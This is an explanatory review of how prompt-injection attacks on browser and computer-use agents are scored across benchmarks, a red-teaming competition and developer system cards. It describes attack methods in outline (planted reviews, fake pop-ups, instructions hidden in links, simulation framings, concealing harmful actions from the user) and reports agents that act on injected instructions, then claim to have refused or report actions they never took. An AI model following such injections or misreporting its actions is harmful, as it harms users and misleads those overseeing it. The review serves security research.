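WASP, a benchmark built by researchers at Meta, runs agents on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers manage shared projects. The attacker is an ordinary site member who can write posts, issues and comments but can't change the page's layout or add pop-ups. The 21 attacker goals include deleting the user's project and replacing the email address on the user's account. Each goal is tested with two innocent user tasks and two ways of delivering the payload, which makes 84 test cases.

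WASP scores every case on two security measures. For the intermediate measure, GPT-4o reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the agent has deviated from the user's task. For the end-to-end measure, a fixed rule checks the outcome, for instance whether the user's data arrived at the attacker's server. Another rule checks whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that stopped work immediately would get a perfect security score.

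Depending on the model and its setup, agents started following the attacker's instructions in 16% to 86% of cases and achieved the attacker's goal in 0% to 17%. OpenAI's o1 did worst on both measures, at 85.7% and 16.7%. To see where attacks failed, Evtimov and colleagues labelled the actions of one GPT-4o agent by hand. In nearly half of the cases, its first action after reading the payload served the attacker. Later it sometimes returned to the user's task, and often it got confused and clicked on things that helped neither the user nor the attacker. The researchers call this "security through incompetence".

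These models are old and the percentages are out of date, but the choice of measure still matters because it can change which attack looks stronger. WASP includes plain-text payloads and payloads that hide the malicious instruction in a link's address. The link version diverted o1 in 98% of cases and the plain version in 74%, but the plain version achieved the attacker's goal more often, in 10 of 42 cases compared with 4 for the link version. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed the same reversal, though with only three completed attacks in total. With GPT-4o, the link version did better on both measures. For two of these three models, a red team that chose its payload by how often it diverted the agent would have chosen the one that achieved the attacker's goal less often.

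*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a paper on social engineering against web agents, gives WASP's attack success rates as 16% to 86% without saying that these are intermediate rates. For o1, the agent at the top of that range, the intermediate rate is about five times the share of attacks that achieved their goal.

### Checking the state of the environment

WASP's end-to-end rule is a state check: it tests whether the attacker's goal was achieved in the environment. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses state checks for agents that operate a whole desktop, including its browser. Its attacks start in a forum post, a chat message or a shared file and take effect on the user's own computer. The benchmark pairs 9 user tasks with 24 attacker goals and includes four variations of each pair, for a total of 864 cases. After each run, a script written for that case checks the result,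 such as whether a system file still exists. The benchmark uses scripts instead of a judge because a judge also has to read the payload and might be misled by it.

They also report an attempt rate, for which GPT-4o judges whether the agent tried to pursue the attacker's goal at all.

| Agent | Attempted the attacker's goal | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
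| Operator | 14.1% | 7.6% |

The gap between attempted and completed attacks is much wider than average for data theft, which takes more steps than deleting a file. When the payload was in a forum post, GPT-4o tried to steal data in 88% of cases but never succeeded, so a state check alone would have given it a perfect security score.

Two other choices affect the completion rates. Liao and colleagues ran each case three times and counted it as a success if any run succeeded. An attack that works 30% of the time would pass this test about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66), so the table doesn't show how often a single attempt works. For the 7.6% figure, they also assumed an attentive user who stops the attack whenever Operator raises an alarm or asks for approval during the attacker's part of the run. If the user approves everything, the rate is 30.9%.

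*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies state checks on a larger scale. The platform simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Each of its 3,876 attack tasks has its own program that inspects the service afterwards, for example to check whether an unauthorised payment went through. An attack succeeds only if it fully achieves the malicious goal.

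The platform especially needs strict checks because a language model writes its attacks and revises them after every failed attempt. With a lenient judge, the attacking model could learn to satisfy the judge without achieving the goal. Chen and colleagues also found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it, so an evaluator that read only the final reply would have recorded a refusal.

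On the platform's browser tasks, the success rate of indirect attacks ranged from 4.5% against Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5 to 62.2% against Google's kit running Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark keeps only attacks that had already succeeded against another agent, so these rates measure how well such attacks transfer, not how often a typical payload works. Some of its indirect attacks also tamper with the descriptions of an agent's tools, which someone who can only post on a website usually can't do.

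### How far the agent went

The benchmarks described so far measure the start and the end of an attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, published in November 2026, measures the steps between them. Its payloads are pop-ups that look like routine notices, such as a message that the user's session has expired. Each pop-up's button leads to an attacker's sign-in page, to an attacker's page requesting a permission, or straight to a file download. The destination is in the page's code but not in the screenshot.

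The benchmark has three measures, which use recorded addresses, actions and server logs and involve no judge:

- *Diversion* means that the agent reached the attacker's page.
- *Engagement* means that it clicked, typed or pressed a key there. A click on empty space is enough.
- *Compromise* depends on the attack. The attacker's server has to receive a request for the file or a granted permission, or the agent has to type something on the sign-in page.

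Without any defence, the agent that saw both screenshots and a list of page elements scored 100% for diversion, 84.7% for engagement and 89.3% for compromise. The agent that saw only screenshots scored 93.3%, 93.3% and 92.0%.

More agents can be compromised than engaged because download attacks have no attacker's page, so they count only towards compromise. The three rates therefore don't describe a single group of runs that shrinks at each stage, and a defence that cuts engagement to zero can still let attacks through. SnapGuard, the detector for screenshot-based agents, cut engagement to 0% for the screenshot-only agent, but compromise was still 24.3%, all of it from downloads. About 131 of the 180 download attacks succeeded, or nearly three-quarters.

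"Compromise" is also a looser criterion than it sounds. Any text typed into the sign-in page counts, even if it is not a real password and the agent never submits it. A download counts once the server receives the request, even if nobody opens the file.

The high rates come from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on pages that were just a picture of a website with the pop-up on top, so the agent had little else to click on. The results are good evidence of where a defence intervenes, but they only weakly indicate how a commercial browser agent would behave on a real site.

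### What happened to the user's task

An attack can also have effects its author never intended, such as disrupting the user's task. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced StakeBench, a benchmark on a simulated online shop that gives each run up to three separate labels. *Attack success* means that the agent achieved the attacker's goal through an action. Mentioning the payload, planning to follow it or getting partway doesn't count. *Task deviation* means that the agent failed at the user's task or materially changed it. *Behavioural irregularity* covers abnormal behaviour such as endless loops or false claims that a product doesn't exist.

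The benchmark has 264 cases. The researchers ran each one three times on four combinations of agent and model, for a total of 3,168 runs. In 1,296 of these the payload was in the user's own request, which assumes a much more powerful attacker. The other 1,872 runs tested indirect injection, mostly through product reviews, with these results:

| Agent and model | Attack success | Task deviation | Behavioural irregularity |
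|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser with GPT-5 | 41.7% | 22.9% | 3.9% |
| NanoBrowser with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 37.0% | 9.8% |
| Browser Use with GPT-5 | 53.0% | 19.2% | 4.9% |
| Browser Use with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.9% | 45.3% | 28.9% |

The two Browser Use agents had almost the same attack success rate, but the one running Gemini failed its user more than twice as often and behaved erratically about six times as often. A benchmark that reported only attack success would not show these differences.

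A GPT-5 judge assigned the labels from the agent's actions and the final state of the shop, using criteria written for each attack. Some criteria are very strict. In one attack, a fake review tells the agent to place three separate orders for an item. If the agent places two, the attack counts as failed, but the deviation label still covers the harm to the user, who has to pay for an extra item.

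Other criteria can overcount successful attacks. In one StakeBench scenario, the user permits the agent to buy a different product if the reviews recommend it, and a planted review does. StakeBench scores the purchase as a successful attack with no deviation from the task, although the agent has arguably done what the user allowed. Wang and colleagues found that such attacks work best when the promoted product is close to what the user wanted. Attacks promoting a product from the intended category succeeded 71% of the time on Browser Use and 79% on NanoBrowser, compared with 31% and 28% for a product from another category. Part of the headline success rate may therefore come from cases where the agent followed bad shopping advice with the user's permission.

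### Joint success

When the agent completes the attacker's goal and the user's task in the same run, researchers call it a joint success. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, use this as their main criterion. After each run, one fixed program checks the attacker's goal and another checks the user's task, both on the same final state of the computer. If *A* is 1 when the attacker's goal is complete and *U* is 1 when the user's task is complete, the joint success rate over *N* runs is:

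$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,U_i$$

Joint successes are worrying because the user gets the expected result and has no reason to look further. StakeBench calls them "stealthy parasitism". They also seem to be common. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, 87.5% to 100% of the cases that achieved the attacker's goal also completed the user's task, depending on the model.

Separate rates for attack success and task deviation limit, but don't determine, the share of runs in which the attack succeeds and the agent doesn't deviate from the task. If attacks succeed in a share *a* of runs and the agent deviates in a share *d*, this joint share is at least *a* − *d*, which is its value when every deviation occurs in a run where the attack succeeds. StakeBench's attacks on the user, such as leaking an address, succeeded in about 50% of runs, and the agent deviated in about 19%. In at least about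 31% of those runs, therefore, the attack harmed the user and the agent didn't deviate from the task.

The joint criterion is too narrow for a general definition of success, though. An attack that deletes a user's files and crashes the browser before the task is done would count as a failed attack. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion covers only attacks that preserve the task.

### When the user is the attacker

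Some benchmarks use the term "attack success rate" for a different kind of test. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrowserART, in which the harmful request comes from the user, not from a malicious web page. The user might ask for a defamatory post or an email that talks someone into revealing their social security number, and the attack succeeds if the agent tries to comply.

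The benchmark has 100 such requests. As a chatbot, GPT-4o complied with 12% of them, but as a browser agent it attempted 74%. When people reworded the requests to get around the model's training, it attempted 98%. To decide whether the agent had attempted a request, a judge used the text the agent typed or the agent's description of its own actions.

BrowserART's result on refusals was important because it showed that safety training for conversation didn't carry over to browsing. It has little bearing on prompt injection, which tests a separate ability. BrowserART's 74% and WASP's 86% are both shares of attempts, but BrowserART counts attempts in which the agent carried out a harmful request from its user, while WASP counts those in which the agent followed an attacker's instructions against the user's wishes.

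### One run under every criterion

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the reviews of a kettle. An attacker has posted a review with a link that supposedly leads to more reviews. The agent opens the link and reaches a form on the attacker's site with fields for a name and home address. The agent types in both, taking them from the user's shop account. When it tries to send the form, a sign-in page appears. The agent types nothing there and ends the run without writing a summary. According to the attacker's server log, the address the attacker wanted never arrived.

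| Criterion | Does this run count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mention of the payload | Probably | The agent's reasoning is likely to refer to the link |
| WASP, intermediate | Yes | The agent left the user's task |
| RedTeamCUA, attempt | Yes | The agent pursued the attacker's goal without finishing |
| Visual-injection benchmark, diversion | Yes | The agent reached the attacker's site |
| Visual-injection benchmark, engagement | Yes | The agent typed on that site |
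| Visual-injection benchmark, compromise | No | The agent typed nothing on the sign-in page |
| StakeBench, attack success | No | The agent completed no harmful action |
| StakeBench, task deviation | Yes | The user got no summary |
| StakeBench, behavioural irregularity | Probably not | The agent stopped without looping or making false claims |
| State checks in WASP, RedTeamCUA and DTAP | No | The address never reached the attacker |
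| Joint success | No | The agent completed neither goal |
| BrowserART | Does not apply | The user asked for nothing harmful |

None of these benchmarks contains this exact attack, so the table applies their rules to a new case. Small changes to the run would alter the verdicts. If the attacker had put the address form on the sign-in page, the first typed character would have counted as a compromise. If the agent had gone back and written the summary, StakeBench would have recorded neither attack success nor task deviation. It classes that combination as "robust behaviour", even though the agent had typed the user's address into the attacker's form.

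### The dispute over strict and loose criteria

The case for strict criteria is that they measure harm. Opening an attacker's page often does the user no harm, whereas a bank transfer to the attacker loses the user money. Agents can also recover after they start following an attacker's instructions, as GPT-4o sometimes did in WASP, and a request for confirmation may stop an attack before its last step. A loose criterion counts all of these runs as successful attacks. Evtimov and colleagues conclude that researchers should demonstrate attacks that keep control of the agent more consistently.

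The main objection to a strict criterion is that an agent can appear secure only because it lacks the skill to carry out the attack. Liao and colleagues took 50 of their most effective attacks and made agents start from the beginning of the user's task, so that they had to find the payload themselves. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25 of the attacks succeeded. In 15 of the 25 failures, the agent never reached the right page, and in 7 it couldn't finish the attacker's task. It ignored the payload in only 3. When they started the same agent on the page with the payload, all 50 attacks succeeded.

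Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with Browser Use. One type of attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started from the shop's home page and 97.2% when it started at the payload. They attribute the difference to runs that failed before the agent read anything malicious, and they expect measured success rates to rise as agents become more reliable.

Results from newer models only partly support this prediction. In the same test from the beginning of the task, Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever got lost, and 38 of 46 attacks succeeded (83%), consistent with the danger suggested by the attempt rates. Against Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, only 25 of 50 attacks succeeded, and the model recognised the injection in all 25 failed attacks. A weak agent's attempts therefore indicate a risk for its successors but don't reliably predict their results, because developers may improve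 the defences at the same time.

Attacks thus had the same 50% success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, but they failed for different reasons. The older agent mostly escaped by accident, whereas the newer one spotted the attack. Only a breakdown of the failures shows this difference, and Liao and colleagues had to inspect the runs by hand to produce one. Completed goals are the right measure for estimating today's losses, but a developer deciding what to fix also needs to know which goals the agent attempted and why each attempt failed.

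### A working definition

The following definition combines these criteria, though none of the benchmarks uses it in full. An attack on a browser agent is a successful exploit if content that an attacker could realistically place causes an effect the user did not authorise, the effect is visible outside the model's own words, and it does not occur without the payload. An effect is a change to an account, device or website, or private information reaching someone who shouldn't have it.

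WASP and StakeBench restrict the attacker to content that an ordinary member, reviewer or seller can write. Evtimov and colleagues explain why with the example of an attacker who controls the form on a shop's checkout page. That attacker can collect every customer's card number without hijacking an agent, so a test that gives the attacker this control reveals little about the risk that the agent adds.

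A successful attack must have **an effect the user did not authorise**. This excludes BrowserART, where the user wants the harm, and tests in which the user tells the agent to do whatever the page instructs. StakeBench's substitute purchases are a borderline case, but a tester can avoid this ambiguity by giving the agent a narrower task.

An agent's reply is poor evidence of whether an attack succeeded. Some agents take the requested action and then refuse the request, and an agent may also report an action that it never completed. In either case, a state check or a server log can show whether the action took place.

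The behaviour counted as a successful attack should be absent when the payload is removed. Control runs test this, but benchmarks use them inconsistently. Wang and colleagues reran a sample of their cases on a clean copy of the shop and found less task deviation and less irregular behaviour. Liao and colleagues also ran their user tasks without payloads, but to check that the agents could finish them.

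The definition doesn't require the attacker's whole plan to work. Two unwanted orders count as an exploit even if the attacker wanted three. The kettle run doesn't count, because the address never left the user's browser. The agent's behaviour is still a weakness worth fixing, since a web page can read what someone types into it before they press any button. A short script on the page could have sent the attacker the address before the sign-in page appeared, and the same behaviour would then have been a successful exploit.

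Attacks that work by persuading the user are not exploits under the working definition, because the user authorises the result, even though the advice behind the decision serves someone else. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied sellers who plant instructions that make a personal assistant promote their product using what it knows about the user. The attack succeeds only when the user explicitly chooses the product. In one of three test environments, the planted instructions raised the share of simulated users who did so by an average of 77 percentage points. Testers who want to cover this risk need a separate measure, such as how often users make the same choice without the seller's instructions.

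## Adaptive attacks, public competitions and developers' own tests

A rule for scoring one run doesn't account for repeated attempts. An attacker whose payload fails can reword it and post it again, or leave it on a page where many other agents will read it.

The rate per scenario counts a scenario as broken if any attempt in it succeeds, so, unlike the rate per attempt, it rises with the number of attempts that each scenario gets. The rate after *k* attempts is the chance that an attacker with *k* tries succeeds at least once. Suppose a test has *m* scenarios, and each try in scenario *i* succeeds with probability $p_i$, independently of the other tries in that scenario. The expected rates after one attempt and after *k* attempts are:

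$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \qquad R_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

If every scenario gets *k* tries, $R_k$ is also the expected rate per scenario. An attacker who sends one email to a thousand inboxes cares about $R_1$. If $R_1$ is 1%, they can expect about ten hijacked agents, even if the outcomes are correlated. An attacker who wants one person's mail and can keep writing to them cares about $R_k$.

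### Repeated attempts

If every scenario had the same probability *p*, the second formula would reduce to $1-(1-p)^k$. This simpler formula can fit poorly, as in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula would then predict a success rate of almost 100% after 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

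With *p* at 17.8%, the formula gives more than 78.6% after only eight attempts. After 200, it puts the chance that every attempt failed at about 1 in 10<sup>17</sup>, yet the attacker had no success in about a fifth of the test.

The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder than others. Anthropic's later tests of this kind use 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14 (57.1% is 8 out of 14), so the attacker probably broke 11 scenarios and never broke the other three. A success probability of zero in those three and an average of 22.7% in the rest would match both published figures. Pooled attempts would then not be independent, because a failure is evidence that the attacker is facing a hard scenario, which makes the next failure more likely.

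Browser agents show the same gap in two system cards, the safety documents that Anthropic publishes with its models. These are the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September. All the rates below were measured without safeguards.

| Test | Rate per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Predicted by the formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
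| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 97.7% | 62.8% (81 of 129) |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31.4% | 8.5% (11 of 129) |
| Fable 5.1, browser | 2.64% | 10 | 23.5% | 9.1% (10 of 110) |

The average attack success rate of 3.7% against Opus 5 combines two very different groups of scenarios. About 48 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, all of them in the same 11 scenarios, where attacks worked about 43% of the time. No attack succeeded in the other 118 scenarios.

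The simple formula gives an upper limit as long as tries within a scenario are independent, because differences between scenarios can only lower the result. An adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the target responded, so later tries may work more often than early ones, and the result can exceed that limit.

### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that sells AI red-teaming. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the event, and the targets included some of those developers' models. Participants saw the models under random false names, so they couldn't easily target one company.

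The 41 scenarios covered agents that call software tools, agents that write code, and agents that operate a graphical interface. The graphical-interface agents, tested in eight scenarios, are the closest to browser agents. Their payloads appeared in sidebars, advertisements and similar places on small custom-built web pages, such as a booking system.

In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of content that the agent was about to read. The attacker could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action the agent had to take for the attack to succeed. Real attackers rarely know this much. But the agent responded only once, so the attacker couldn't keep pressuring it over several exchanges.

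In most scenarios, a successful attack had to cause the harmful action and keep it out of the agent's reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on concealment and, in some scenarios, on further criteria such as misleading the user. Every score had to exceed 7. The organisers based this threshold on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

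After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two scoring choices affect how to interpret these figures.

Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts. The published rates count every unsubmitted attempt as a failure. Most surely were failures, but participants may not have submitted every success, so 3.2% is probably a little low. Dividing by submissions instead gives 12.8%, which is too high because participants submitted the attempts that looked promising.

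The concealment rule has a larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also passed the judge. For Opus 4.5, about a quarter passed, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. Concealment matters because a user who notices an attack may be able to limit the damage, but reading about the attack in the summary helps little if the user's files have already gone to a stranger.

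The results here also depend on whether successes are counted per attempt or per scenario. Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate per attempt, yet participants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios and broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These final results exclude four scenarios from a trial round.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use. Effort was uneven, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning turned off, to be fair to models that lacked it. All 13 models now have successors, and the ranking is more out of date than the findings about how attacks spread.

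### Which attacks transfer

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model. These rates are much higher than the competition's because every attack in the set had already worked at least once.

How well attacks transferred depended heavily on which model they had first broken. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A red team that develops its payloads on a cheap, weak model will therefore learn little about a strong one.

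Some attacks needed very little adaptation. A single participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical payloads that presented the situation to the agent as a simulation with its own control panel, and the family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These 63 reported successes may be one problem for a defender, and they are far from 63 independent observations in a statistical analysis.

Some attacks failed when repeated, even on the model they had originally succeeded against. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

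### Anthropic's browser figures

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures for browser agents. Its current test runs models in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, against attacks by professional red-teamers. Each scenario gets ten attempts, and a program inside the test environment checks whether the injection succeeded. Anthropic selects scenarios in which the agent always encounters the payload, so an agent can't score well by failing to reach it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in RedTeamCUA.

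| Model | System card | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | July | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | July | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | July | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | July | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Fable 5 | September | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 1 of 110 |
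| Fable 5.1 | September | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Opus 5 | September | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Sonnet 5 | September | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Auto mode uses probes to check incoming content for injected instructions before the model acts on it, and a classifier to block dangerous actions. The zero result for Opus 5 led to headlines such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, although the article explains that the figure holds only with auto mode on. For Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts.

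Neither configuration matches the setup of a user who leaves auto mode off. Cowork always runs the probes, so that user's risk probably lies between the two columns, but Anthropic doesn't say where. Anthropic also doesn't report with these results how often the agent still finished the user's task, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would also score zero.

The main reason for caution is that the attackers didn't adapt to Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. Anthropic explained in September that red-teamers had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and that the test then applied them to newer models. The July card had called the test adaptive, but red-teamers probably developed its scenarios in the same way. The competition results suggest that attacks developed on a weaker model tend to fail on a stronger one, so part of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may reflect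 the age of the attacks. The July results for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 show that the test still separates models, though not by general ability, since Mythos 5 did almost as badly as Opus 4.8.

In an earlier test, Anthropic gave an adaptive automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment against the version of the Chrome extension that launched with Opus 4.5. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Each figure is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% represents between about 30 and 45 successes. Without a success rate for each environment, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether those successes all came from one badly defended environment or were spread over more than twenty.

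In the September results, a safeguard against misuse also seems to have made injection easier, a weakness in the product that a test of the model alone would miss. When Fable 5.1's safety filters suspect a request about hacking or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 handled only 11% of the browser attack attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. Attacks succeeded about 17% of the time when it answered, compared with about 0.9% when Fable 5.1 did. Attempts that trigger the filters may differ from the rest, so the switch to the older model may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and classed all of their scenarios as low severity.

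The models in the table are no longer Anthropic's newest. The company has since released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Other developers have disclosed less. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on prompt injection benchmarks but didn't break them down by type of agent or number of attempts, and Google said only that Gemini 3 was more resistant than its predecessors. For later models, Anthropic's cards include a comparison that Gray Swan built from its competitions. In the July version, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% of the time with 15 attempts, compared with 0.2% and 2.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5. In the September version, after Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, the success rate with 15 attempts was 4.8% for Opus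 5, and the lowest rate for another developer's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The comparison covers tool use, coding and graphical interfaces but has no separate browser category.

### Automated attackers

Human testers are expensive, and developers want a test they can repeat for every model. Gray Swan's Shade, which Anthropic uses to test coding and computer-use agents, combines automated search and reinforcement learning with ideas from human testers. Its reinforcement learning rewards the attacking model when an attack works, so the model produces more attacks like it.

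For coding agents, Gray Swan trains the attacker on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the new ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 5's results with extended reasoning on show how much the outcome depends on the attacker:

| Test of Opus 5 as a coding agent | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| July, original attacker | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
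| September, original attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker, probes on | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

Between the first two rows, Anthropic began including the fallback to an older model, which answered 57% of the requests. The jump to 90.93% came from an attacker that Gray Swan had trained for longer on a wider range of attacks. These figures don't measure the rate for browsers. But a better attacker broke every scenario within six weeks of the July figure of 0.56%, which a reader could reasonably have taken to mean that Opus 5 was close to immune as a coding agent.

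Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test that doesn't represent expected threats, because it has practised on the same scenarios it attacks. Real attackers don't know a target's exact set-up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is fair for a company's private agent but weaker for a consumer browser agent, since an attacker can install the same product, practise on their own account and send a victim only the payload that works.

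Some automated attackers also choose where to put the payload. MUZZLE, a framework for testing web agents that appeared in February 2026, first records how an agent carries out a harmless task. It uses the record to find places on the pages where a payload is likely to have an effect, writes a payload to suit the context, and revises it using the record of each failed run. It found 37 attacks on four web applications, including two that took the agent from one application into another. Because this figure counts the attacks found, it can't be compared with a success rate.

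Fixed checks like those in DTap and SIR help keep an automated attacker from learning to satisfy a lenient judge, but wrong settings can still distort the results. Gray Swan discovered that runs of the Claude 5 models labelled as having no extended reasoning had used it because a default had changed. The published rate for Opus 5 as a computer-use agent without reasoning was 0.39% in July and was corrected to 3.57% in September.

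### What zero successes can establish

A defence that allows zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios may still have a true failure rate above zero. If an attacker could break a share *p* of all such scenarios, the chance of seeing no success in *n* randomly chosen ones would be $(1-p)^n$. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 129, that chance is about 27%.

The upper end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which a perfect score would have a probability of only 2.5%:

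$$(1-p)^n = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

This gives 2.8% for *n* = 129 and 3.3% for the 110 scenarios in the September test. A one-sided 95% bound uses 0.05 instead of 0.025, which gives 2.3% for 129 scenarios, close to the common approximation 3/*n*.

The bound of 2.8% is an upper limit on the share of scenarios that an attacker with ten tries would break. Using all 1,290 attempts would lower the two-sided bound to 0.29%, but it would treat ten tries at one scenario as ten independent pieces of evidence. The results without safeguards show that the tries are not independent, since there would have been no successes against Opus 5 if Anthropic had left out those 11 scenarios.

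Even the 2.8% figure is valid only if the 129 scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that matter. But Anthropic chose them, and the payloads probably predate the model. The results can't be used to bound the success rate of attacks outside the set. Similarly, nobody could have predicted how well the stronger Shade attacker would do from the original attacker's failures, however many there were.

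In August 2026, within weeks of the July card, Zenity Labs demonstrated a takeover of Claude in Chrome using a single prepared email. The model and settings may have differed from those in Anthropic's test. Even if they were the same, the two results would be compatible, because Zenity had written a new attack and the bound covers only attacks like those in the sample.

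## What happens when published attacks are repeated on newer models

Published success rates go out of date quickly because developers retire models and train the next ones to resist known attacks. A team about to deploy a browser agent may therefore find rates only for models it won't use. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested hand-written versions of techniques with published success rates of 42% to 98%. They succeeded in 0 of 140 multi-step runs against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

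### The test and its results

Saban built eight small websites, including a staff portal, a bank and a shop, and wrote 24 tasks for them that take up to 12 actions each. In six simpler tasks, the agent only has to read something. The 56 attack templates were written by hand in ordinary prose, many of them from descriptions in earlier papers. Some are hidden in the page's code, some appear as pop-ups or banners, and some rewrite the labels on a form. Their goals range from leaking data to making the agent stop before it finishes.

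Each template contains a canary, such as a web address that no real site can use or an invented employee number. After a run, a program searches the text the agent typed and the addresses it opened for full or partial matches to the canary, and checks for unauthorised changes. In one run, Sonnet 4 copied the format of an employee number from a fake notice but filled it with placeholder letters. Saban logged this separately because no real number leaked. Saban read every run the program flagged and a tenth of the others.

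| Test | Models | Runs | Runs flagged as successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step reading tasks | Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | 564 | 36 |
| Multi-step tasks | Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | 31 | 1 |
| Varied system prompts | Sonnet 4 | 24 | 0 |
| More elaborate deceptions | Sonnet 4 | 16 | 0 |
| One attack from each of eight categories | Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 54 | 2 |
| Rewritten page elements | Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 40 | 0 |
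| Varied system prompts | Sonnet 4.6 | 24 | 0 |
| Techniques from earlier papers | Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 40 | 0 |

The total of 793 runs makes the study look larger than it is, because 564 were single-step tasks on two older models. The newer models account for 158 runs, and Saban excluded 18 of these, all on one banking task, leaving 140. By the study's counts, 82 of the 140 runs used Sonnet 4.6 and 58 used GPT-5.4, and four of the 140 contained no attack.

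By the method described earlier, zero successes in 140 runs gives an upper bound of 2.6% on the success rate, but the runs are not independent because they repeat about thirty templates. In the two tests whose tasks Saban names, the newer models worked on only four different tasks.

A small set of tests varied the system prompt. One version told the agent to follow any instructions or notices on the page, and the attacks still failed on both Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the models' training and not from warnings in the prompt.

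### Successes that Saban discarded

The only flagged run among the older multi-step tests was a "denial of service" against GPT-4o. A notice said the task was already complete, and the agent stopped. But GPT-4o could not complete any of these tasks even without an attack, because it kept clicking the same spot and never typed. The task would have failed anyway, so Saban was right to discard the run. Including it would have made the attack success rate against GPT-4o 17%, or one in six.

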